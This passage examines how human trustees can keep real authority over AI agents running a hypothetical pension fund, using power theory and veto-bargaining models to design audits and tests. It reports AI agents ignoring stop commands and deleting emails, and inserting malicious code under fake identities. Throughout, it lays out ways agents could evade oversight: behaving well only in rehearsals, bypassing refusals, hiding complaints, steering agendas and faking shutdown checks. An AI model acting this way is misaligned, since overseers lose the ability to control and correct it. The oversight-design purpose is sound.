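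In both versions, the AI system calculates human power from its own model of the world. If the fund's agents reported that the trustees had 12 bits of power, a regulator would have to recalculate the figure from an independent model before relying on it.

### Rehearsals

The fund's ordinary records are a poor basis for estimating M. The trustees tend to refuse proposals that look bad, and the agents might have abandoned many of those anyway. If so, comparing approved proposals with refused ones would make the trustees look more powerful than they are.

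A rehearsal avoids this by choosing the refusals at random. The investigator runs a copy of the agents in a simulated fund, gives them several hundred past proposals, and approves or refuses each one by coin toss. The investigator then checks what the fund owns a month later, which leaves time for the agents to bring back a refused proposal. With 200 approvals, 200 refusals and the rates given above, the estimate of M would be 0.08, give or take about 0.05. That would distinguish the trustees' influence from zero, but not measure it precisely.

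The investigator should change the general instructions as well as the votes, and in both directions. Agents that favour shares for their own reasons will obey an instruction to buy more of them, so their response to an instruction to buy fewer is much more informative.

But a rehearsal may miss obstacles that the agents would meet in real life, because simulated trades don't move real prices and simulated pensioners don't hire lawyers.

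### Leaders who died in office

Experimenting on a real institution is often impossible or wrong, but an accident sometimes changes who is in charge at an effectively random moment, which economists call a natural experiment. Ordinary changes of leader are misleading because presidents are more likely to lose elections when the economy is doing badly, as Olken points out in the lecture slides *Leaders*. A change in growth after an election might therefore have nothing to do with the new president.

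Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths in office to get around this problem. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and 105 of them died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since economic trouble might have provoked them, and had enough data to study 57 of the deaths from illness or accident. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

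They tested whether growth changed by more than it normally does in a country when its leader died, not whether it rose or fell on average, because a death might replace a good leader with a bad one or the reverse. The variance of the changes was 31% higher around the deaths than it would otherwise have been. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths were responsible. Growth beforehand also didn't predict when leaders would die.

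The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 percentage points. It was stronger in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect on growth when democratic leaders died. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did.

Later work partly supports these findings. Jones and Olken, in *Hit or Miss*, compared successful and failed assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004 and found that killing an autocrat tended to move the country towards democracy. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test and also found that political leaders have significant effects, particularly outside democracies, but found little evidence that chief executives affect how their firms perform. But *Leader Value Added* reports that few individual leaders have a statistically significant effect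 on growth, and that leaders outside democracies are no more likely to have one than leaders in democracies. Leaders could still matter as a group even if the data are too noisy to show which ones do, but the disagreement about autocrats remains.

The more serious difficulty for judging authority is that growth may change without following anyone's wishes. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao in the period with data and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mao's rule probably made a great difference to growth, but presumably he wasn't aiming for slow growth. The study therefore shows that outcomes depended on who was in charge, but not that they moved in the direction the leader chose.

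The test can also miss real power. If a dead leader's successor wants the same things, growth won't change, however much control each had. The result for democracies could mean that their leaders have little influence over growth, or that elections tend to produce similar leaders.

A regulator that supervised several hundred pension funds could run a version of this study on funds whose trustees died or fell ill suddenly. If investments changed towards what the new trustees wanted, that would be good evidence that they depend on what trustees choose. No change would be harder to interpret, since funds may well appoint people who resemble their predecessors.

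### Faking dependence

Dahl noticed that a voting record can make someone look influential when they aren't. He imagined a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. If the senator guesses perfectly, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against, so he tops the ranking. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A trustee who predicted what the agents would do anyway, and voted accordingly, would look equally powerful. Dahl's remedy was to find out what people did before the vote and ignore the cases in which they only followed the majority. He admitted that such evidence is hard to get even for the Senate.

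A randomised rehearsal rules out the chameleon, because a coin toss sets the choices independently of what the agents will do. But agents that could tell a rehearsal from real business might obey only in the rehearsal. They could also follow the exact wording of every refusal and get the same result another way. If the trustees refused to let them buy shares in a mining company, for example, the agents could buy a fund that mostly held those shares. M would be 1 for the purchase the trustees refused and close to 0 for the risk they wanted to avoid.

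Inspectors can make this harder by deciding in advance to measure an outcome the trustees care about, such as the fund's total exposure to mining, rather than what happens to a particular proposal. They should also pick the proposals themselves. If the agents chose, they could pick decisions that made no difference to them and let the trustees get their way every time.

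## Power over decisions, over agendas and over desires

A test of whether outcomes follow the trustees' votes covers only the questions that come to a vote. The pension fund's agents could respect every refusal and still decide most of what happens, because they prepare what the trustees vote on. Political scientists argued over a similar problem in American cities from the late 1950s, and eventually distinguished three "faces" of power. People can have power by getting their way when a group makes a decision, by keeping questions from coming up, or by shaping what others want so that no conflict arises.

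### Winning the votes

Dahl studied power by examining decisions in New Haven, Connecticut. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he recorded whose proposals on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed what. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Different people were most influential in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

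If the agents drop all ten proposals that the trustees refuse each week, the trustees have won every open disagreement, and by Dahl's method they are the most powerful people at the fund.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses whatever people keep out of the decisions. One of their examples was a New Haven commission that never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose.

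### Keeping questions from coming up

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) define "nondecision-making" as what happens when prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. It differs from deciding not to act, because nobody in charge need ever consider the matter. For example, school administrators in a small town that sociologists called Springdale kept serious grievances to themselves, although nobody had ruled against them. They knew that the town's leaders held rural values, were mostly not professionals and settled everything by unanimous vote.

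The fund's agents could keep questions from the trustees in several ways. All 2,000 weekly decisions go to the board, but the agents might label 1,900 of them "routine", and the trustees might approve those in a single vote. One of the 1,900 could be a change in how the agents read medical reports, which will decide several hundred claims for early retirement. Complaints aren't proposals, so they don't appear among the 2,000. The agents might receive three hundred letters from retired bus drivers about late payments and tell the board, in one line, that some members had concerns about processing times.

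The agents could also choose which options the trustees see. Suppose there are 20 workable investment policies, and the agents offer the three that the trustees would rank 12th, 15th and 19th. The trustees choose the 12th. The agents would have carried out whichever of the three they chose, so Dahl's measure is 1 for each option, but the agents never offered the 11 policies that the trustees would have ranked higher. The trustees usually have even less control when they can only accept or reject a single proposal.

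Even with a complete list of options, whoever sets the order of voting may determine the result. Suppose two of five trustees rank the options bonds, shares, property; two rank them shares, property, bonds; and one ranks them property, bonds, shares. Bonds would beat shares by 3 votes to 2, shares would beat property by 4 to 1, and property would beat bonds by 3 to 2. If the board votes on two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option that enters last always wins, as long as the trustees vote for what they prefer each time. The agents could therefore choose the winner by setting the order, even though every trustee voted freely.

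The political scientist Matthew Crenson found good evidence of agenda control in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). As Lukes (2005) describes in *Power*, Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. Gary depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. The company seldom took part in the debate. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and one campaigner wished that they had put up a fight. According to Crenson, the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up for years.

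Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so comparing the two cities can't establish which difference mattered. Crenson examined interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and that cities concerned with business development tended to ignore dirty air. Likewise, without hiding anything, agents could keep the board so busy with printing contracts that it neglected questions about pensions.

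### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz still required a grievance. In a later book, *Power and Poverty* (1970), they said that an investigator who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the existing arrangement. Lukes attacked this presumption in a 1974 essay, which *Power* reprints. He thought the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. They may then accept their position because they can't imagine an alternative, or because they think their position is natural or even value it.

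Suppose a trustee joins the board wanting the fund to hold plenty of cash for a coming wave of retirements. After three years of briefings that open with a ranking of pension funds by annual return, she mainly wants the fund to move up the ranking. She never rejects a proposal, because the agents propose what she now wants, and she gets an answer to every question she thinks to ask.

She may also have changed her mind for good reasons. Lukes was unsure whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because it changes what people think but they accept the reasons for themselves. Whether the agents have captured her preferences therefore depends on how they changed what she wants, not just on the fact that they did.

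Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) is the classic attempt to observe both agenda control and the shaping of desires. It studies Clear Fork Valley, a poor coal-mining area in Kentucky and Tennessee where outside companies controlled the land and minerals. Gaventa asked why people with such good reason to rebel mostly seemed to keep quiet. He examined the growth of company control, the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933, and which issues did and did not come up in local politics. He argued that power kept some issues and voices out of politics and, at its most extreme, led people to accept and even defend an unjust arrangement.

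Silence looks the same whatever its cause, but the history helps to interpret it. Where people once protested and lost, later silence is harder to explain as contentment, though it could still come from fear. James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa might have overlooked resistance that people hid from researchers as well as from elites. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited*, calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his earlier book. He describes two community organisations that grew out of activists' research into unequal land ownership in the region. People who organise once they learn who owns the land probably never came to like the arrangement, so the valley seems better evidence of agenda control than of shaped desires.

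The behaviour of trustees who never object would be just as hard to interpret. Lukes borrows a list from the sociologist Charles Tilly of reasons why people submit, such as that they get something in return, that resisting is too burdensome, or that they are unaware of their true interests. Trustees would cast the same votes whether they approved everything because returns are good, because each refusal brings 40 pages of follow-up, or because the agents have shaped what they want.

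### Observing what did not happen

Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that might have happened instead. He thought that outsiders who chose which of these were important would prejudice their results. Another critic, Raymond Wolfinger, said that when people don't behave as a theory predicts, we can't tell whether someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

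Bachrach and Baratz answer that although nobody can see a nondecision, an investigator can see the grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. Lukes adds that power may exist even when it is hard to demonstrate. He would require reasons to think people would otherwise have acted differently, and an account of how someone prevented them from doing so. Crenson's study offers both. Polsby himself accepted that researchers could study outcomes many people in a community wanted and didn't get, so the objection doesn't rule out looking for ignored complaints.

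Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the term "nondecision" fails to distinguish covert control from a general bias in the system. Either can keep the bus drivers' complaints from reaching the board, but the remedies differ. If the agents deliberately withhold complaints about themselves, the trustees should probably replace them, whereas a filter that happens to drop short letters may only need fixing.

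Lukes doesn't require intent either. He would say a drug company exercises power over the public if it sells a dangerous drug without checking whether it is safe, because it could have found out. He would not say this of cigarette companies before anyone suspected smoking was harmful. By the same reasoning, a developer that never tests which complaints its model leaves out of summaries can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

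An agenda audit would look directly for questions the trustees should have been asked but weren't. This should be easier at the fund than in a town, because the fund can keep every letter, recorded call and medical report. The trustees would first write down, without the agents' help, which matters should come to them as separate questions. They might choose any matter that affects more than 100 members, moves more than 1% of the money or involves an alleged mistake by the agents.

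An auditor would then draw items at random from the raw record, as it stood before any agent sorted or summarised it. A sample from the 2,000 weekly decisions would miss anything the agents left out when they drew up that list. Reviewers who didn't know what had happened to each item would judge whether it should have reached the trustees, and the auditor would compare their answers with what the trustees saw. If the trustees saw only a vague line about processing times, the auditor would count the bus drivers' letters as not passed on.

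Suppose the record contains 10,000 items a month and the auditor draws 500 at random. The reviewers think 20 of these should have reached the trustees, but only 12 did, so the agents filtered out 40%. For the whole record, that suggests about 160 wrongly filtered items a month, although the true number could plausibly be between 80 and 310. The auditor should also draw more heavily from items that involve many people or a lot of money, because random sampling is bad at finding rare, important items. If ten items in the month were vital, a random sample of 500 would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

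The auditor could check the options by asking an outside adviser to list the workable policies before seeing the three that the agents offered. The auditor should also count the questions and options that the trustees added, and how many of those options they adopted. A board that added nothing all year may have had nothing to add, so the count is weak evidence by itself. Agents could also inflate the count by leaving out an obvious option for the trustees to add.

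The audit can find only what someone recorded. If the agents answer the telephone and write the only notes of the calls, the auditor sees only the agents' summaries. Members who, like the Springdale administrators, have given up complaining leave no letters, so the auditor would need to interview some of them too.

### Who knows what people really want

A further problem with the idea that power can shape desires is that it seems to require an outsider who knows what people would want without that influence. Polsby objected that analysts who assign "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever the members disagree with them. In the same way, someone who favours holding cash could dismiss the trustee's new enthusiasm for returns as manipulation.

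Lukes answers that people identify their own real interests when they choose with relative autonomy, independently of the power in question. He suggests looking at periods when control relaxes, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at what people do when they get a chance to escape it. In India, for example, many Untouchables converted to religions that preached equality, which Lukes takes as evidence that they had not simply accepted the caste system. He admits that such evidence is never conclusive. It was easy to say what the people of Gary would have chosen, since hardly anyone wants to breathe poisonous air, but reasonable trustees may disagree about cash and shares.

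Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, defends the outsider by denying that people have privileged access to their own reasons. An observer may be able to explain people's actions in ways they wouldn't recognise. An outsider could therefore be right about the trustee, but we would still need evidence that this particular outsider was right.

By 2005 Lukes thought he had been wrong to define power as affecting people contrary to their interests. He said that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use, and that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. He also admitted that he had treated people's interests as unitary, when they are often multiple and conflicting. He still defended the idea of real interests and the claim that people can be dominated through their beliefs and desires.

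These revisions make his account easier to apply to the fund. If the agents can shape what the trustees want, they have power over the trustees, even if they steer them towards excellent investments. An investigator therefore doesn't have to know whether cash or shares would serve the members better, or judge what a trustee's true interests are. The investigator only has to find out whether the trustee would have come to want higher returns without the agents' influence, though that is still difficult.

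### Someone has to set the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz took much of their argument from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out" and thought this was true of every political organisation. If he was right, the trustees' authority isn't necessarily ceremonial just because agents filter the board's business. Human staff have always decided which letters a board sees, and trustees who read all 10,000 items a month would have little time to decide anything.

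The trustees' control over the agenda depends on whether they can change the filter. They need to be able to see the sorting rules, inspect what those rules leave out, and add questions and options of their own, and their changes have to last. Suppose they order the agents to send them every complaint about ill-health retirement individually. They control that part of the agenda if the complaints are still arriving individually six months later, but not if the agents have gone back to summarising them. The power to change the rules is of little use to trustees who don't know what they are missing, so even a board with obedient agents needs the audit.

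The proposed criteria for real authority protect against different kinds of power. A working veto, understanding and enough time to review help the trustees prevail when they oppose a proposal. To control the agenda, they also need information that doesn't pass through the agents and some control over how the agents pursue their goals, because agents that are free to choose their methods will settle many questions that nobody puts to the board. The requirement that the agents have not captured the trustees' preferences protects against power over desires. The ability to replace the agents matters for all three kinds of power, since trustees who can't manage without them may have to accept their proposals, their agenda and their briefings.

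## What a working veto consists of

A veto is the power to stop a proposed action. It doesn't include the power to choose a different action or to reverse one that the pension fund's agents have already finished. Those are separate powers, and an organisation may give people some of these powers without the rest.

An override replaces the agents' decision with the humans' own, as when the trustees grant a bus driver the early retirement that the agents denied him. An amendment changes part of a proposal and lets the rest go ahead. A pause halts activity without settling what should happen next, and a reversal undoes an action's effects. People often confuse pauses with reversals. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and stopping it from changing customer records doesn't correct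 the ones it has already changed.

Reversal is also harder than an "undo" command suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must need no one else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In one of the paper's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. Trustees who undid a week of benefit rulings by restoring last Friday's database could also erase every change of address members had sent in since.

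### Five ways a veto can fail

A veto is useless if agents ask for approval only after the act has become irreversible. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, warns of humans who get a choice "only after the consequential action has begun". Suppose the agents write to 10,000 members announcing a 3% rise in pensions and then ask the trustees to approve it. The trustees can refuse the rise, but they can't undo the announcement. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the harder an action would be to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand.

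A refusal must also take effect without the agent's cooperation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her emails although she had told it to ask first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost her instruction when its software condensed the record of their conversation, and it carried on despite repeated commands to stop. PC Gamer quoted her as writing, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." Her veto depended on the agent obeying her messages, so when it didn't, she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

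Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts a case from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and that refusal didn't depend on the agent's agreement. The trustees would have a similar veto if the fund's bank released money only on their own signatures.

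Next, a refused proposal must not be able to return under another name. The trustees might refuse to hand the fund's telephone line to an outside firm, and the agents might then propose a "temporary capacity agreement" with the same firm, renewable every month. A proposal can return legitimately, though. The UK Parliament rejected Theresa May's Brexit deal three times, and each time MPs knew what they were refusing. People may even refuse a proposal in order to get a revised one.

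Boards that vote by majority are especially vulnerable to repeated proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a single agenda setter who can keep making proposals until a deadline, adapting each one to the votes so far. Given enough rounds, she gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. In the paper's three-voter example, she needs three rounds, and all three voters end up with a policy they like less than the one they started with. Each proposal passes because a majority foresees something worse if it fails. Any one of those voters could have prevented this with a personal veto by refusing every proposal. The deadline also matters, as earlier research found that unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter.

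The person who refuses also needs standing, meaning a recognised right to have the refusal count, and enough time to use it. A bus driver who objects to a ruling on his retirement has no vote on the board, so the agents may treat his objection as ordinary correspondence. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that people who are affected by an agent but never delegated anything to it need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. The trustees have standing, but only 50 hours a week between them. If each refusal required a written justification that took three hours, they could refuse at most 16 times a week.

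Finally, the fallback outcome, or what happens if the humans refuse a proposal and nothing replaces it, has to be bearable. If trustees are allowed to refuse the only available payment run, but doing so would leave every pensioner without money on Friday, they can hardly use their veto. This failure is easy to miss because the rules about refusing can still be perfect.

### The take-it-or-leave-it model

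*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how the fallback affects a veto, with local referendums on school budgets as the motivating case. Officials who want to spend as much as possible propose a figure, voters accept or reject it, and the law determines what the schools get if voters reject it.

The same reasoning applies to a board with a veto. Suppose the trustees must decide how many percentage points to add to the fund's holding of shares. They want 4 and the agents want 10. Each side prefers results closer to its own number, and the trustees accept a proposal that is exactly as good for them as the fallback.

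If refusal leaves the holding unchanged, the fallback is 0, which is 4 points below what the trustees want. They will accept anything up to 8, which is 4 points above it, so the agents propose 8. If refusal would instead force the fund to sell shares, for a fallback of −4, the trustees would accept anything up to 12 to avoid that, so the agents propose 10, which is what they want. But if refusal leads to an increase of 4, the trustees get what they want by refusing and have no reason to accept anything else.

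When the fallback *q* is below 4, the trustees accept anything up to 8 − *q*, and the result is 8 − *q* or 10, whichever is smaller. Each one-point drop in the fallback moves the result one point towards the agents, until they get all they want at *q* = −2. A fallback between 4 and 10 stands, because the trustees won't accept anything higher and the agents won't offer anything lower.

A veto gives the trustees less real authority when the fallback is worse. Suppose approval leads to 10 and refusal leads to a fallback of −4. By Dahl's measure, the trustees then have the greatest possible power over the decision, yet the result is what the agents would have chosen if the trustees had no veto. Real authority therefore requires more than a yes-or-no vote that would change the outcome.

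Requiring approval for more things can make matters worse. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because otherwise voting no would mean having no schools. They also thought that "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal to review US government programmes from a starting point of zero, might strengthen agencies whose programmes nobody wanted to lose. Similarly, a strict rule that no pension goes out until the trustees approve it would let the agents attach almost anything to the payment run.

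The model assumes a single vote and a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out that if there may be another offer, a veto-holder can refuse something she prefers to the fallback in the hope of getting something better. However, the proposer also learns from each refusal what she would accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who is unsure what the veto-holder wants offers her a menu, and she frequently gets her favourite option. The trustees would therefore gain from being hard to predict, but this is probably not much help against agents with a record of every vote the trustees have cast. Agents that also write the briefings have a further advantage, since *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) shows that a proposer can gain by revealing only part of the truth when the two sides' aims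 are likely to differ enough.

### Amending and proposing

If the trustees could amend proposals freely and the agents had to carry out the result, the trustees would change 8 to 4 and the fallback would no longer matter. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals.

A limited power to amend may achieve nothing, because the agents can raise their proposals to offset the cut. Suppose the trustees can cut any proposal by up to 2 points and the fallback is 0. The agents propose 10 and the trustees cut it to 8, which is the same result as before. If the limit were 5 points, the agents could propose 13 and still end up with 8.

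The trustees also need someone to draft their alternative, work out its cost and put it into effect. If only the agents can do that, they might reply that an increase of 4 would take until next quarter to arrange, and the fallback would apply in the meantime.

Letting an approver choose from a menu is a compromise between a single proposal and a free choice, but it doesn't always help. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, consider an approver who often can't tell whether a proposal is good for her. In their example, the proposer chooses from eight workable policies and the approver can judge his choice only a quarter of the time. He offers something that benefits both sides in about 84% of cases, yet she approves only 34% of proposals, because she knows he might have picked one that benefits him alone. A broad enough menu can make both better off, but a narrow one can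 make agreement even less likely. Frequent refusals are poor evidence of a strong veto, since an approver may be refusing good plans that she can't tell from bad ones.

### How dependence worsens the fallback

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter can't change the fallback. In Oregon, one of their examples, each school district could raise an amount based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year without a vote. At the pension fund, the fallback is whatever the fund can still do without its agents' help, and that can change without any change in the rules.

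Suppose the fund starts with experienced staff who could carry out the trustees' own plan if the trustees rejected the agents' plan. The staff retire and nobody replaces them, because the agents do the work well.

| Year | If the trustees refuse | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff carry out the trustees' plan | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | The remaining staff manage half of it | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Nobody can place the trades, so nothing changes | 0 | 8 |
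| 7 | Contracts that only the agents can renew lapse, forcing some sales | −2 | 10 |
| 9 | More contracts lapse, forcing more sales | −4 | 10 |

The figures are invented, but the mechanism requires only that the fund gets worse at managing without its agents. The trustees have the same legal veto in year 9 as in year 1. They approve the proposal every year, and they are right to, because refusing would never get them anything better. The agents don't have to deceive anyone or plan any of this. Over the nine years, the trustees go from getting exactly what they want to having no effect on the result, but an inspector who looked only at the rules and the votes would see no change.

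The trustees could protect themselves by writing a default investment plan each year as the fallback and paying an outside firm to carry it out whenever they refuse a proposal. That would keep the fallback close to 4, provided the firm could carry out the plan, which the fund would have to test. How much the fund would lose by giving up the agents altogether is a separate question.

### Indicators of a working veto, and how to fake them

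An inspector can measure how quickly a refusal takes effect. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access to systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill should cover agents working as a team, because one may carry on a task that another has dropped. The inspector should compare the measured time with how long the action takes to become irreversible, since the time means little on its own. The AI Security Institute isolated the relevant machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers in July 2026, but an hour would be far too slow to stop a bond sale. The measurement is also easy to fake. Eurasia Review describes a case in which a screen confirms the stop while another agent continues through a separate service, so the inspector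 should take the time from the bank's records.

The share of refused actions that recur shows whether refusals last. The inspector could follow each refused matter for six months and check whether any new proposal would have the same effect, even under a different name. Agents could keep the share low by splitting a refused contract into ten small ones, or by adding decoy proposals and dropping them once the trustees refuse.

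The burden of refusing includes the trustees' time, any penalties, and the harm from the fallback. An average can hide a heavy burden on important decisions. If nine refusals of printing contracts take five minutes each and one refusal of a change in investment policy takes 12 hours, the median is still five minutes. The inspector should report the burden separately for important decisions and include decisions the trustees considered refusing but didn't.

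The share of actions that are still reversible when the humans see them is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models, and Claude, one of those models, classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classified the tools available to agents instead, and labelled as irreversible 115 of the 203 tools that change anything. Their labels are drafts, and a reviewer agreed with only about half of those he rated. The two figures are compatible because agents may use the reversible tools far more often. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task, but the ratio is known before the work begins, so it can't show whether anybody saw a particular action in time to reverse it.

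Agents could get a high score by offering vetoes only on trivial decisions. Suppose they asked the trustees in advance about all the minor, reversible decisions, but carried out the 10 that set investment policy before showing them to the trustees. Then 99.5% of the week's decisions would be reversible when the trustees saw them. The inspector should therefore report the share separately for each kind of decision, as with Dahl's measure.

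## Vetoes that are never used

The pension fund's trustees refuse ten proposals a week. Suppose that all ten concern printing, repairs and other small contracts, and that the trustees have never refused any of the ten weekly proposals that set investment policy. They would then approve 520 investment policy proposals in a row each year. We can't tell from those approvals whether their veto over investment policy still works or stopped working long ago.

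### Power and its exercise

In *Power* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as a disposition, a property defined by what something would do in certain circumstances. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a person can have the power to stop a bond sale without ever stopping one. Morriss calls equating a power with its use the "exercise fallacy." An investigator would commit this fallacy by concluding from the 520 approvals that the trustees had no power over investment policy.

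Morriss also warns of the "vehicle fallacy", which is confusing a power with whatever gives rise to it, such as money or a legal right. One example would be treating the trustees' formal authority as proof of their real authority.

Abilities are another kind of power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Morriss distinguishes them from "ableness", which is what a person can do in their actual circumstances. A trustee who understands bonds has the ability to spot a bad sale and refuse it, but she may lack the ableness to refuse it in time if 400 other proposals are due the same afternoon. Real authority requires ableness, so the trustees' qualifications can't show that they have it.

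### Four explanations for the same record

The agents may drop any policy they expect the trustees to refuse, much as the mayor of New Haven may have avoided proposals that a city commission would oppose. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. If the agents drafted 700 policies last year and discarded 180 that they expected the trustees to reject, the trustees shaped investment policy a great deal without refusing anything.

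The trustees may never use their veto because the agents propose what the trustees would have chosen after careful study. Or they may dislike many proposals but approve them because refusing would have worse consequences. The veto may also no longer work. If the bank stopped checking for the trustees' approval after a software update, the trustees could record a refusal in the minutes and the trade would still go ahead.

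| Why the trustees never refuse | Approvals in a year | If they refused tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| The agents drop what the trustees would refuse | 520 of 520 | The policy would stop |
| The agents are right | 520 of 520 | The policy would stop |
| Refusing costs too much | 520 of 520 | The policy would stop, at a price the trustees won't pay |
| The veto no longer works | 520 of 520 | The policy would go ahead |

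Each explanation makes an unbroken run of approvals almost certain, so the run gives no reason to prefer any one of them. An investigator who started by giving each a 25% chance would still give each 25% after ten years and 5,200 approvals. The record is evidence against the possibility that the trustees have a working veto that is easy to use and the agents often propose policies the trustees dislike.

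The investigator needs other evidence to tell the explanations apart. Discarded drafts would suggest that the agents anticipate what the trustees want, especially if the drafts changed when the trustees' wishes did. If an outside adviser who hasn't seen the proposals recommends much the same policies, the agents may just be right. Trustees who admit in private that they wanted to refuse, and can say what they would have lost by refusing, probably have a veto that is hard to use. The most direct way to find out whether a veto is broken is to refuse a proposal and see whether it goes ahead anyway.

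The explanations can also combine. If the bank has stopped checking but the agents don't know that, they may keep dropping policies the trustees dislike. The trustees would then get their way because of the agents' mistake, until the agents discovered it. Anticipation also depends on accurate forecasts. Agents that learned the trustees' tastes from refusals made five years ago may be deferring to people who have since left the board.

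### Vetoes that vanish when someone tries them

Some vetoes would pass every inspection and still fail when someone tried to use them. Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to define dispositions. By the obvious definition, a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that detects any contact with a live wire and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live while no conductor touches it, but no current would flow if one did. Philosophers call dispositions that vanish when triggered "finkish".

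A veto is finkish if everything needed for a refusal is in place until someone tries to refuse, and the attempt removes part of it before the refusal takes effect. For example, the fund's software might contain a continuity rule that reclassifies any refused investment policy as an emergency measure, which needs no approval. An inspector who checked the trustees' legal rights, the bank's procedures and the agents' current instructions would find nothing wrong, whereas a veto that had already broken would fail at least one of those checks.

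In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis proposed a definition under which Martin's wire counts as live after all. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has an intrinsic property that would help cause the response if the thing kept that property long enough. One of his examples is a glass whose owner, a sorcerer, would cast a protective spell the moment anyone struck it. The glass would never break, but Lewis still calls it fragile because it has the same structure as other fragile glasses.

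By similar reasoning, trustees with a finkish veto do have a veto, even though they would lose it if they tried to use it. This reasoning is no use as a test of authority, though it may be right about glass. The fund's members care whether the policy would go ahead after the trustees had refused it and everyone had reacted to the refusal. A veto also depends on banks, courts and software, so it isn't an intrinsic property of the trustees.

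### Kings, a grand duke and a governor-general

Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in March 1708. The bill concerned a militia in Scotland, and her ministers advised her to refuse it because a French fleet was on its way there with the Stuart claimant to the throne. Even that refusal therefore carried out her ministers' wishes.

Nobody has tested whether the royal veto is dead, as Bagehot thought. George V considered refusing assent to Home Rule for Ireland in 1914 and decided against it, so the consequences of refusing may partly explain why the veto goes unused. Another reason may be that drafters anticipate the monarch's objections. Parliament asks for the monarch's consent in advance when a bill affects the Crown's own interests, and in 2021 the Guardian reported on papers from 1973 in which the Queen's lawyer pressed officials to change a draft law that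 could have revealed her shareholdings. This kind of influence would not appear in a list of bills that received royal assent.

Australia's governor-general, who represents the monarch, could legally dismiss a prime minister, but for 74 years none did. In 1975 the opposition held up the budget in the Senate, and the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, refused to call a general election. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam and replaced him with the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser. The dismissal showed that people were wrong to think the power was obsolete because nobody had used it. Fraser won the election that followed by a wide margin.

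Kerr gave Whitlam no warning. He later said he had feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him first, since she appointed and removed governors-general on the prime minister's advice. If that fear was justified, Kerr's power was close to finkish, and it worked because he took Whitlam by surprise. The fund's trustees could hardly surprise agents that keep their diaries, write their briefings and sort their letters.

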